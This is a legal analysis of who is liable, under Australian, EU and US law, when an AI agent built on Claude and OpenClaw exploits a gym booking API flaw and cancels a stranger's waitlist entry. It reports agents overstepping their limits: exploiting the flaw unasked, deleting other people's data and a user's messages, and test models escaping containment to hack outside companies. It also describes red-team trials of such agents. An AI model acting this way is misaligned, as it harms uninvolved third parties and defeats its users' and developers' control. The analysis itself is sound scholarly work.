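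The instruction "Use only options open to ordinary members" resembles a precaution that Graham Barlow, who wrote TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, adopted after the incident. He now adds a line to every agent prompt telling the agent to use only what an ordinary user could and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This takes seconds and is good evidence of care. However, an agent might treat cancelling a stranger's entry as an option open to ordinary members, because the server accepted the request from a member's account. "Use only the buttons in the app, and never change another person's booking" would be clearer.

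An agent may also ignore the instruction. Neely argues that telling an agent how to behave is no substitute for a limit it cannot cross. A user who has watched an agent disobey such an instruction could not reasonably rely on it again. But if the user had no reason to distrust the agent and it removed the gym-goer anyway, the user would probably not be negligent, and the gym-goer would have no claim against them, even if the agent had clearly caused the loss. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

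### Would more care have saved the place?

Under section 51 of the Wrongs Act, the gym-goer must prove that Bird's negligence was a necessary condition of the harm, and that it is appropriate to extend Bird's liability to that harm. The first part requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if Bird had taken the precaution he omitted.

An enforced approval step passes this test easily if it covers individual requests to the server. Bird would not have learned about the cancellation from a general request for approval to "try to improve the waitlist position". A written instruction is less certain to pass, because the gym-goer would have to show that the agent would probably have obeyed it.

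Bird's agent reportedly removed the stranger without the words "by any means" in its instructions, so a user who did say them could argue that they made no difference. The gym-goer would do better to argue that the whole arrangement was careless, including the lack of supervision, than to rely on the phrase alone.

If the agent removed the stranger before Bird asked his question, causation depends on how much warning he had. In the account Schneier quotes, the agent reported the early bookings within minutes of receiving its task. If the removal followed almost immediately, Bird could hardly have been expected to stop the agent in time, but if he left it running for days after the report, he had plenty of time to turn it off or set limits.

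Bird might argue that the agent's own choice broke the chain of causation. A free and deliberate act by another person can do that, but the agent is not a person, and the chance that it would act on its own was the reason to supervise it. The vendor's missing check would not break the chain either, since it was already missing when Bird connected the agent, but it could affect how a court shared the blame.

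Bird may also have had a second chance to prevent the loss, since the class was later that week, according to the ABC report that Schneier quotes. By then he knew what had happened. The law doesn't usually require people to rescue strangers, but it demands more of someone who helped create the danger. If his email reported only the flaw, the gym-goer could argue that he should have added a sentence asking the vendor to put them back.

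## What the makers of the model and the agent software answer for

A stranger who has no claim against a careful user might try to bring one against the software's makers. In the gym case, these were Anthropic, which charges for access to Claude, and Peter Steinberger, who gives OpenClaw away. Claude runs on remote servers, so Anthropic can change or withdraw a model after releasing it. OpenClaw runs on the user's own hardware, as IBM notes, so Steinberger has little control over a copy on someone's laptop.

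Steinberger said that the latest models usually refuse to behave like this. He also told Information Age that "this can be done with any harness, not just OpenClaw". A harness is the agent software around a model.

He is probably right about other agent software. The model's output determines which requests the software sends, and any agent software with web access could send them. But a court can find that a whole industry's normal practice was careless, so being no worse than the competition is only a partial defence.

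Two sets of tests bear on whether the latest models usually refuse. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the security firm Aikido built a mock gym booking site with the two weaknesses Bird had described and connected it to an April 2026 version of OpenClaw running Opus 4.6. In nine of ten runs the agent got around the booking window, five times after the user's first message. In two runs it also cancelled another (fictitious) member's reservation, although nobody had told it to exploit a flaw. Aikido had turned off the model's extended reasoning, and said that more reasoning would probably have produced more refusals.

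Anthropic tested two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of an incident involving an earlier model. Both took harmful actions much less often than the earlier model, but still "at concerning rates", and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Steinberger seems right that models are improving. He may also be right to say "usually", but the exceptions still harm third parties, such as a stranger whose booking disappears.

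Aikido's results also make Bird's story more believable, because the combination he reportedly used does behave this way. But they cannot confirm what the vendor's software did, because Aikido built its site from reports of his story.

### What a claimant would have to prove

The removed gym-goer could try several legal routes against either maker, and they differ most in the losses they cover.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Losses that count | Does it cover a lost waitlist place? |
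|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in design, testing or warnings | A duty of care, carelessness and resulting loss | Injury and property damage; lost money only exceptionally | Probably not |
| Australian manufacturer rules | A safety defect and resulting loss, without carelessness | Injury; damage to household goods, land or buildings | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect and resulting damage, without carelessness | Injury; property damage; loss of non-professional data | Almost certainly not |
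| Misleading conduct under Australian law | A misleading statement in business that led to the loss | Any real loss, including lost money | Possibly, if someone relied on such a statement |

### Careless design and testing

According to the Queensland Law Handbook, a manufacturer owes a duty of care to anyone it should foresee as likely to suffer injury or damage from a defective product, and the duty requires only reasonable care. The gym-goer's claim would therefore not fail just because they were a stranger to both makers. The kind of loss is still an obstacle, as it was in the claim against Bird, and a court would worry even more about making a company liable for every account its model might touch. The other elements would still matter in a claim over a serious injury.

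Foreseeability is much easier to prove against Anthropic than against Bird. Before releasing Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Anthropic warned in the model's system card, a technical document about its behaviour, that it could be "overly agentic" and sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer-use settings without first asking permission. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that the model had found over 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software during Anthropic's tests, choosing its own methods. A company that knows its model is good at finding flaws and sometimes acts without permission can foresee that it may exploit a flaw without permission. Bird's agent did this, most likely about twelve weeks after the model's release.

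Steinberger had some warning as well. Summer Yue, who leads safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported in February that OpenClaw had suddenly started deleting her messages in bulk, according to Krebs on Security (2026). An assistant that deletes things its user wants to keep may well delete other people's things too. Steinberger could argue that the episode revealed a danger only to users, because the messages were Yue's own, but that argument seems weak.

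Releasing a product with a known risk is not necessarily careless. Carmakers, for example, sell cars knowing that some will crash. The gym-goer would need to identify something a reasonable maker would have done differently. He or she might argue that Anthropic should have given the model more training to ask before taking irreversible actions, or tested it more on websites with ordinary security gaps, and that Steinberger should have made the agent wait for approval by default.

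Andrew Kay of Illumio told Information Age that model builders must make sure their products are fit for release, but that security cannot depend "solely on whether an AI understands what is appropriate". His second point strengthens Anthropic's position and weakens Steinberger's, because if nobody can fully rely on a model's judgement, the agent software is an obvious place for an independent control. Niusha Shafiabady likewise criticised OpenClaw for giving a model tools and access "without strong guardrails".

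Such a control is hard to build because a request to cancel Bird's own place and a request to cancel a stranger's may differ only in an identifier, which software that works with thousands of websites can't readily interpret. Requiring approval for every cancellation would avoid that problem but interrupt users more often. It would work only if the message to the user made clear whose booking would be cancelled.

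Causation is also easier to prove against the maker of the agent software than against Anthropic. An enforced approval step would have saved the place if Bird had understood the request and refused it. Against Anthropic, the gym-goer would have to show that a more cautious model would probably have left the entry alone. If Aikido's two cancellations in ten runs reflect the true rate, and better training would have cut it from 20 to 12 per cent, that training would have prevented 8 in every 20 removals, or 40 per cent, and the claim would fail. The rate would have to fall below 10 per cent for prevention to be more likely than not. Ten runs are far too few for a reliable estimate, because two cancellations in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

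### Failure to warn

In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant argues that the maker should have told users about a danger it knew or should have known about. The claimant must also show that a warning would have changed what happened.

Anthropic can point to its system card, although few people booking a gym class would read one. A short message when a user first connects the model to a website would be much more useful. But a warning could have protected the gym-goer only if Bird had acted on it, and he apparently left the agent connected after it told him about the early bookings. Anthropic could argue that a user who ignored that message would have ignored a general warning too.

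The system card helps Anthropic show that it disclosed the risk, but it also helps a claimant show that Anthropic knew about the risk before anyone was harmed. Companies might respond by writing less down, which would be bad for safety. A court could reduce that incentive by treating silence about a risk the company should have found as at least as damaging to its defense as a written record of the risk.

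### Australia's manufacturer rules

Under the Australian Consumer Law, a claimant can sometimes recover from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. Section 138, quoted in LegalVision's *Am I responsible if my customers hurt themselves using my products?*, makes a manufacturer liable if it supplies goods in trade or commerce, the goods have a safety defect, and the defect injures an individual. Three related sections cover losses from another person's injury and from damage to certain property.

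The statute's definition of "goods" includes "computer software" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). OpenClaw easily fits this definition because users download it. In *ACCC v Valve* (2016), the Federal Court treated downloaded video games as goods for the same reason. Claude is harder to classify as goods because Bird never received a copy of the model. His computer only exchanged messages with it, which looks more like a service, and the manufacturer rules cover only goods.

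Like the paid product, which may be excluded as a service, OpenClaw may fall outside these rules, in its case because it is free. A donation counts as a supply only if it is for promotional purposes, and free software closely resembles a donation. A claimant would have to show that Steinberger was using OpenClaw to promote something, such as another product or his own professional services.

The definition of "manufacturer" includes anyone who imports goods whose actual maker has no place of business in Australia. Read literally, it might cover an Australian who downloads foreign software. Even then, Bird would not be liable, because he did not supply OpenClaw to anyone in trade or commerce.

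Goods have a safety defect if they are less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A court considers how the maker marketed them, what warnings came with them, what people might reasonably do with them, and when the maker supplied them. Krebs on Security describes OpenClaw as designed to take the initiative on its user's behalf, so people should expect some initiative, but they are still entitled to expect that it will not interfere with strangers. Steinberger's remark about newer models would not prove that an older one was defective, because the statute does not let a court infer a defect solely from the later supply of safer goods.

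A court could avoid most of these questions because the rules do not cover the gym-goer's loss, whether that is the lost place in the queue or the value of the missed class. According to the government's Product Safety Australia site, they cover injuries, and economic loss caused by damage to other goods, land, buildings or fixtures. LegalVision explains that the other goods must be of a type people typically use for personal, domestic or household purposes. A waitlist entry is a row of data in a business's database, not a computer program, so the reference to software in the definition of goods does not cover it.

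Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) describes a separate right to sue manufacturers whose goods breach certain guarantees, such as acceptable quality. A consumer who acquires the goods has this right, as does anyone who gets them from that consumer. Bird might qualify for OpenClaw, but the gym-goer acquired nothing from either maker.

### Misleading claims about what a model will do

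Section 18 of the same statute prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, and a person who loses money because of it can sue for that loss. The person does not have to show injury or property damage, so this is the only claim for which the gym-goer's kind of loss is not a major obstacle. The gym-goer would still have to prove that they lost something of value.

It is hard to find a misleading statement here. Suppose Anthropic had advertised that Claude would always ask before changing anything. The statute treats a claim like that, about the future, as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it, and the company must produce some evidence that it did. The system card's warning that the model sometimes acted without asking would make that harder. But the press accounts of the gym case do not report any such promise, and the warning gave users reason to expect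 the opposite.

The gym-goer might not need to have read the advertisement himself. In *Janssen-Cilag v Pfizer* (1992), the Federal Court accepted that a company could recover losses caused when a competitor misled other people. The gym-goer could therefore argue that Bird relied on the promise when he let the agent work unsupervised. The claim would depend on Bird's evidence, and as a head of AI he might have trouble persuading a judge that he had believed an advertisement. Steinberger's comments to Information Age came too late to have misled Bird.

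### Europe's new rules

The European Union has had rules on defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Chambers notes that Australia modelled its rules closely on them. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the EU's 1985 rules, is much better suited to software.

The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 7 May, changed this from "after 9 December". The old directive continues to cover products placed on the market before 9 December, so without the correction neither directive would have covered a product placed on the market that day. Member states have until 9 December to write the new rules into national law, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The version of Claude that Bird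 named came out in February, so the new rules would not have covered it even if he had lived in Berlin.

The Australian doubt about whether Claude is goods or a service would not apply to a later model, because the text from the Council of the European Union (2024) treats software as a product whether it is stored on a device or used through the cloud. Its preamble also counts AI system providers as manufacturers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article on what the Directive means for businesses, adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

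Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository is not normally a commercial activity. Supplying software for a fee is, as is supplying it in exchange for users' personal data, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Steinberger's liability would therefore depend on how he, or whoever supplied OpenClaw, made money from it. If a company built the free version into a paid assistant, the company, not Steinberger, would be liable for defects in OpenClaw.

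Bird assembled his assistant himself, so he could count as a manufacturer under the Directive, whose definition includes a person who makes a product for their own use. But the Directive exempts anyone who neither put the product on the market nor used it in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist booking gym classes would be exempt.

The rules on proof favour claimants. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that the product is likely to be defective, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI works. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains responsible for the resulting harm. It can avoid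 liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be very hard for a company that had described the behaviour in its system card.

The gym-goer could recover only for a type of loss that the Directive covers. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and property damage. It also covers the "destruction or corruption of data" that nobody uses for professional purposes. The agent did destroy data, and a claimant could argue that a place in an exercise class is a private matter. But the gym used the same entry to run its business, and the preamble excludes data with any professional use, even if it also has private uses. The preamble also says that pure economic loss should not trigger liability by itself. The claim would almost certainly fail, although it would be stronger than in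 Australia.

If an agent instead deleted a stranger's family photographs from an online album, the EU rules could cover the cost of recovering them. The Australian rules probably would not, because the photographs are neither goods nor part of a building.

### The directive Europe withdrew

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, it aimed to set uniform rules for some aspects of non-contractual liability for damage involving AI. It would have helped people prove negligence and similar claims, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did.

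The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. One parliamentary committee had called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission approved the withdrawal in July 2025 and made it official that October, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

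The proposal would have helped a gym-goer in some countries more than in others, because national law would still have determined which losses could be compensated. French law has a general rule that people must repair damage caused by their fault, and it does not exclude lost money as a category. Germany's main negligence provision protects listed interests such as health and property, so it ordinarily leaves out pure economic loss, and a presumption about causation would not have changed that.

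Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Later in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing back AI liability rules. A Green member said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in your house. Product liability already covers that sort of accident, and the gym case is a better example of what it leaves out.

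### American courts

American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court held in *Rodgers v. Christie* that a risk-assessment tool used in New Jersey bail decisions was not a product under the state's statute. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily. The claims could concern defects in the app, but not the ideas and expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

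The distinction would help a claim about an agent, because a cancellation request is something the software does to a database and is hard to describe as an idea or an expression. But American product liability also generally requires injury or property damage. California restricts negligence claims for lost money alone, too. In 2019 its Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover the income they had lost. AB 316 does not change that, because it only removes a defence.

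### Why a disclaimer doesn't bind a stranger

OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, which is common in open-source software. The licence provides the software "as is" and says that the authors are not liable for any claim, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". Anthropic has separate terms for consumer subscribers and for customers who pay by usage, and both limit its liability. The terms that applied to Bird depend on how he was paying for Claude.

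Terms like these work because the user agrees to them in return for the software or the service. The gym-goer agreed to nothing, received nothing from either maker and probably did not know they were involved. A contract between two parties cannot take away a third person's right to sue.

Disclaimers have limits even against users. Australian law does not let a supplier contract out of the manufacturer rules or the basic consumer guarantees. No contract term or national law may limit a maker's liability to an injured person under the EU Directive. But those protections do not cover every commercial loss. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the new Directive would not change that because it does not cover lost money.

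A disclaimer can still affect a stranger indirectly. In *Mallonland*, the warnings on the seed bags counted against the farmers even though the producer had not sold them the seed directly, but the farmers could at least read the bags. Business terms also often include an indemnity, a promise by the customer to repay the supplier if someone else sues it. Such a clause would not stop the gym-goer from suing Anthropic, but if valid, it could require the customer to repay Anthropic afterwards. A user who skims the terms might think they concern only the supplier's liability.

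### When the developer was also the user

In the gym case, the makers could argue that someone else had set the task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not have that argument for the incidents they disclosed in July and August 2026, because each company was running its own model in a test.

The OpenAI incidents included the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools. RMIT University's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* (2026) counts four affected organisations for OpenAI and three for Anthropic. According to Information Age, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave the model internet access.

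The developer trained the model, set the task and built the barriers meant to contain it. There was no user or separate maker of agent software to blame. Geoff Webb, an AI researcher at Monash University, told SBS News that the problem was OpenAI's belief that the system couldn't escape. In negligence terms, he was criticising the containment. A company that tests whether its model can break into computers can easily foresee what will happen if the model reaches a real one.

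Despite the doubts Stan raised, the possible defendant is fairly obvious. It is harder to say which losses a court would make that defendant pay for. A company that spends a week investigating an intrusion has mostly lost money and staff time, so it faces the same restriction on economic loss as the gym-goer, but it has a better case than the gym-goer on knowledge, control and the size of the loss.

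Product liability would be of little use to the companies affected. Australia's rules require a supply of goods, and a developer testing an unreleased model has not supplied it to anyone. Under the EU Directive, only individuals can receive compensation, not companies, and an unreleased product is covered only after someone uses it commercially within the Union. The no-fault rules therefore mostly don't cover a developer's newest models during testing, when the developer may know least about how they behave. Jahangir's interviews covered this gap because the debate in Europe now includes harm that occurs before a product goes on sale.

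As in the gym case, criminal liability would be hard to establish, at least under the Australian offences, because a developer that believed its model was attacking a practice target did not know it was entering a real company's system. That would change if staff noticed the mistake and let the test continue.

The reports by SBS News, RMIT University and Information Age mention no lawsuit or prosecution, but they show that the affected companies were far better placed than the gym-goer to bring a claim. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion itself, and OpenAI then publicly admitted responsibility. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, still objected that the public was "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" to find out what had happened.

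Kay suspected that the disclosures also served as "highly effective hype marketing". But a developer that has publicly described how capable its models are at breaking into computers will struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen one of them doing so for a customer.

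## What the booking vendor and the gym owed the person removed

Unlike Bird, Anthropic and Steinberger, the gym had a relationship with the removed gym-goer, whom it had accepted onto a waitlist. A customer can have rights under a contract that a stranger lacks. The vendor, which wrote the code, may have no contract with the gym-goer.

### The chain of contracts

Press reports name neither business, so outsiders cannot read their actual terms. Gyms and their software suppliers usually have contracts like these:

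| Parties | Usual contract | Could the removed gym-goer enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gym-goer and gym | Membership or class pass | Yes |
| Gym and vendor | Software subscription | No |
| Gym-goer and vendor | The booking app's terms of use, if it has any | Perhaps |
| Bird and gym | His own membership | No |

As a rule, only the people who make a contract can sue on it. Even if the vendor promised the gym that its software was secure, the gym-goer could not enforce that promise in Victoria. In England, however, a 1999 statute lets outsiders enforce a term meant to benefit them, but the parties can exclude that right, and software contracts commonly do.

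Some booking apps ask each user to accept the vendor's terms when opening an account. If this one did, the person removed may have a direct contract claim against the vendor. Otherwise, the contract claim is only against the gym, which could then try to recover its costs from the vendor. The gym could also suspend Bird if his membership terms forbid interfering with other people's bookings, though that would not compensate anyone.

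### Due care and skill

The Australian Consumer Law adds promises to consumer contracts whether or not the business wants them. Section 60 guarantees that services supplied to a consumer in trade or commerce will be "rendered with due care and skill" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). According to Fitzroy Legal Service's *Consumer guarantees*, the supplier must use an acceptable level of skill or technical knowledge and take the care needed to avoid loss and damage.

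A court would probably treat the waitlist as part of the gym's service for both members and casual visitors, even though a place on it is free. A member's fee pays for the whole arrangement, and the gym can't separate out the free part any more than a hotel that serves spoiled food at a "free" breakfast can say that the guest paid only for the bed. The gym has a better argument against a casual visitor, who pays only when they get into a class. But the statute defines services to include benefits and facilities that a business provides or will provide, and a gym runs a waitlist to fill classes it charges for.

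Section 60 requires the gym to run the list with care, but it does not guarantee anyone a place in the class. The gym would argue that it took care by choosing an established product whose code it could not read. However, the section covers how the services are rendered, whether or not the supplier was personally at fault. If a gym hires a contractor to run part of its service and the contractor does it carelessly, the member has still received a careless service. On that reading, the gym would be liable for the vendor's missing check even if nobody at the gym did anything wrong. This is probably the gym-goer's most promising claim against anyone.

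Section 61 separately guarantees that services will be fit for a purpose the consumer has made known, expressly or by implication. The purpose of a waitlist is obvious enough, but this guarantee is less useful here than section 60 because a consumer cannot recover under it if the failure occurred only because of someone other than the supplier, its agents or its employees. The gym could blame the vendor and Bird. That exception does not apply to section 60.

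A consumer can recover reasonably foreseeable losses, which would include the value of the lost chance and may include disappointment. In *Moore v Scenic Tours* (2020), the High Court held that a passenger could claim for disappointment after floods turned much of his European river cruise into a coach trip. The amount for an exercise class would be small because a class, unlike a cruise, is sold only partly as a pleasure.

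### What the terms can exclude

Gyms often make members sign broad waivers, but section 64 voids any contract term to the extent that it excludes or restricts the consumer guarantees. A vendor with its own user terms could not avoid this by choosing Californian law, for example, because section 67 preserves the guarantees if Australian law would otherwise govern the contract.

Recreational businesses can exclude the service guarantees for death, injury and disease under an exception that Australian Contract Law's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth) Section 139A* sets out as it stood in 2018. The last item on the exception's list is vaguer and covers any other "circumstance" or "occurrence" that may be "disadvantageous to the individual". A court would probably confine this item to harms like the physical and mental ones listed before it, even though its literal wording could cover losing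 a place on a waitlist. If it covered every disadvantage, Parliament would have had no reason to write the list. The waiver form reproduced in Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Recreational businesses* also refers to death or injury, so a standard Victorian gym waiver is unlikely to affect this claim.

A gym has more freedom to promise less in the first place. Its terms could say that waitlist positions are only a guide and that staff may reorder the list. The customer could challenge such a term as unfair, and an unfair term in a standard-form consumer contract is void. The statute presumes that a contract is standard form unless the business proves otherwise. A power to reorder the list when an instructor falls ill seems fair. A term that let the gym carelessly lose entries and owe nothing would be much harder to defend, and section 64 might make it void anyway.

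According to Consumer Protection WA's *Consumer guarantee*, the due-care guarantee covers services costing up to $100,000 whatever the buyer uses them for, so a small gym can itself be a consumer in its contract with the booking vendor. But because people don't ordinarily buy booking software for personal use, section 64A lets the contract limit the vendor's liability to supplying the service again or paying for someone else to supply it. The vendor can't rely on that limit if the gym shows that doing so would be unfair or unreasonable. A court would consider the two sides' bargaining power, whether the gym could have bought similar software without the limit, and whether the gym knew or should have known about it.

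A small gym could therefore have to pay its members more than it can recover from the vendor. It cannot limit what it owes its members in this way, but the vendor's limit on what it owes the gym may be valid.

### Was leaving out the check careless?

Without a contract, the gym-goer would have to sue the vendor in negligence, and the loss would still be purely economic. The claim would be stronger than one against Bird on several points that mattered to the judges in *Perre*, especially control. A court might still refuse to recognise a duty over a missed gym class. If it did recognise one, or if the missing check had caused a physical injury, it would have to decide whether the omission was careless.

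Much of the evidence would come from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes ranked lists of security risks. *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, from the professional association ISACA, describes OWASP as the standard for helping developers and security teams understand web application risks. The kind of flaw the agent reported, known in the industry as "broken object level authorization", is first on OWASP's list for APIs. Auth0's *How Fine Grained Authorization Solves Critical API Security Risk* notes that it was first in both the 2019 and 2023 editions.

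SC Media's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10* describes OWASP's own example, which is much more serious than a gym class. A carmaker's app let people control cars by vehicle identification number without checking that they were authorised to use them. The recommended precaution is also well known. Rapid7's *OWASP TOP 10 API Security Risks* (2023) advises developers to make this check in every function that uses input from a user to reach a stored record, which includes a cancellation function.

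In 2023 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and two American agencies warned in *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* that attackers could read, change or delete data by sending requests that name another valid user. A vendor could therefore hardly claim in 2026 that nobody had foreseen the problem.

The vendor's lawyer would argue that OWASP's list is voluntary, that a flaw can rank first partly because so many developers leave it in, and that a mistake competent people often make is not necessarily negligent. This is partly right, since the law requires only reasonable care and all large programs contain errors. But a common mistake is different from an accepted practice. Section 59 of Victoria's Wrongs Act can protect professionals whose way of working is widely accepted as competent by many respected practitioners. Even if software developers qualify, the vendor would struggle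 to find respected ones who consider it competent to let members cancel one another's bookings.

The server's checks on bookings and waitlist additions complicate the vendor's position. They help the vendor to some extent, because they show that the developer took authorisation seriously and missed one case. They would also help rebut any suggestion that the vendor was reckless or indifferent to security.

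On the question of ordinary carelessness, the two checks probably hurt the vendor more than they help. They show that the vendor understood that one customer might try to act on another's record and already had code to prevent this. Extending that code to cancellations should have taken little work. The Wrongs Act also requires a court to consider the burden of avoiding similar risks, so the relevant burden is that of reviewing every operation in the software, which takes longer than adding one line. But a vendor can do this systematically by creating two accounts and using one to try each operation on the other's records. That seems a modest burden for a company whose product is a shared booking list, so the omission was probably careless. The vendor's internal records might change that view, for example by showing that it ran such a test and a later update removed the check.

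A negligence claim against the gym is much weaker. ExecutiveGov's *US, Australian Agencies Release Advisory on Mitigating Web Application Vulnerabilities* quotes the agencies as saying that these flaws are "hard to prevent outside the development process", and the gym did not develop the software. The advisory was also addressed to organisations that use web applications, so a gym should take some care in choosing a supplier, but it would be unreasonable to expect its manager to find a flaw that the software's developers had missed.

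Both businesses would be in a worse position if they learned of the removal before the class and did nothing. The complaint would then no longer depend on how hard it is to write secure code.

### Could the vendor blame someone else?

The vendor might argue that even if its code was careless, someone else's wrongful act caused the loss, which lawyers call a break in the chain of causation. *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the agent acknowledged it should have used a dry run instead of a live request. The vendor could cite that admission, but the agent's choice cannot break the chain for the vendor any more than it could for Bird. Bird was at worst careless, and a second person's carelessness doesn't normally excuse the first person. In *Chapman v Hearse*, for example, the second driver's carelessness did not excuse Chapman.

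The argument would be stronger if a user had deliberately exploited the flaw, because the vendor could then rely on the High Court's decision in *Modbury Triangle Shopping Centre Pty Ltd v Anzil* (2000). Tony Anzil managed a video shop at a shopping centre in Adelaide. One night in July 1993, about half an hour after the shop closed, three men attacked him in the centre's car park and badly injured him. The car park lights were off, although his co-manager had complained about this to the centre's owner. The lower courts awarded him $205,000.

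The High Court reversed the award by a majority. Chief Justice Gleeson wrote that people ordinarily have no duty to stop others from committing crimes, even foreseeable ones. The owner controlled the lights but not the attackers, whose behaviour was unpredictable. In his view, leaving the lights off might have made the attack easier, just as providing a car park did, but it did not legally cause the injuries. He left room for exceptions in special relationships, such as those between employer and employee or school and pupil, and he set contractual obligations aside. Justice Kirby dissented. He wrote that the danger was "not only predictable – it was predicted", and pointed to the complaints.

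Like the shopping centre's owner, the vendor cannot control what its users want to do, but it does control which requests its server carries out. The attackers in *Modbury* needed nothing from the centre except darkness, whereas nobody could delete the waitlist entry unless the vendor's software made the change. An authorisation check exists mainly to stop unauthorised changes, so it would be odd if the vendor could escape responsibility for omitting the check because someone then made such a change.

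The High Court considered a similar reply in *Adeels Palace Pty Ltd v Moubarak* (2009). Early on New Year's Day 2003, a fight broke out at a licensed restaurant in Sydney. A man who had been hit in the face left, came back with a gun and shot two people. The victims argued that the restaurant should have had security staff. The court held that the restaurant owed its patrons a duty to take reasonable care to protect them from violence. It distinguished *Modbury* partly because the victims' complaint was about control over who could enter and stay. The complaint against the vendor is close to that one.

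The two men still lost, because they had not proved that guards at the door would have stopped an armed man bent on revenge. They pointed out that a shooting was "the very kind of thing" the restaurant had a duty to guard against. The court replied that this may help decide how far liability should extend but does not prove that guards would have prevented the shooting. The same distinction applies in Victoria.

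The removed gym-goer could much more easily prove that a check on cancellations would have worked, because a server does not have to persuade or overpower anyone, and this one's other two checks had reportedly worked. The check would very probably have kept the gym-goer on the list. If the gym-goer proved this, the check's purpose would be a good reason to hold the vendor liable, and the broken-causation defence would probably fail.

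The vendor could still use these cases to argue that it owed no duty. Both involved serious physical injuries, and in *Adeels Palace* the court relied heavily on liquor legislation that already required the licensee to prevent violence. No comparable licensing law covers booking software. The closest equivalent is privacy law, which requires many businesses to protect the personal records they hold.

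### The duty to secure personal information

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 requires the organisations it covers to take reasonable steps to protect personal information from misuse, interference and loss, and from unauthorised access, modification or disclosure. A waitlist entry linked to a customer's account is personal information because it shows where and when a particular person wants to be. Deleting it without permission is the kind of interference the Act is meant to prevent. The missing check would be strong evidence against whichever business was responsible for it, but one successful deletion does not prove a breach, because the Act requires only reasonable steps.

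The Act can apply to small gyms, though many would assume they are exempt. According to *Small business*, a guide from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less are exempt. Health service providers are covered whatever their size, and OAIC's *What is a health service provider* says that a gym is one when it collects health information. A small gym is therefore probably covered if it asks new members about injuries, pregnancy or heart conditions, but may not be if it takes only a name and a card number.

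Bird called the vendor a major software provider, which suggests a turnover well above $3 million. A smaller vendor could be exempt from the Act even if it stored gym members' health details, because, as the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Small business exemption* explains, a small business can hold such information without being a health service provider. In that case, the Act could apply to a suburban gym but not to the company that wrote its software and stored its data. The gym still has to take reasonable steps to protect records under its control, so it could not simply blame the vendor.

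The regulator has encountered this problem. OAIC's *Part 4 exemptions* describes an IT provider that held another business's data when a breach occurred. The provider, which was under the $3 million threshold, destroyed evidence about the breach and refused to cooperate.

### Did anyone have to report a data breach?

A business covered by the Act must notify the regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely after someone gains unauthorised access to personal information, or after the business discloses or loses it in certain circumstances. The business may not have to notify them if it acts promptly and serious harm is no longer likely as a result.

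The altered record probably does not meet this test. The duty to secure information covers unauthorised modification, but the notification rules deal with information reaching the wrong person, and cover lost data only if someone is likely to see or disclose it without authority. Deleting an entry makes it inaccessible, so a business could breach its security duty by allowing the deletion without having to notify anyone.

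Exposing the identifier is closer to an ordinary data breach, because Bird's account received information about another customer. The identifier, as printed by The Next Web, is a string of letters and numbers with no name in it, so Bird probably could not match it to a person. Even if it counts as personal information, his having it seems unlikely to cause serious harm. The gym and the vendor therefore probably had no duty under these rules to tell the gym-goer, although it would have been decent to do so.

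The answer could change if the software also gave members one another's names and class times. That could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner by revealing where they will be. A business that suspects a notifiable breach must assess it promptly and take reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. After Bird's email, a careful vendor would have checked what else members could see or change through their accounts, not just the one cancellation.

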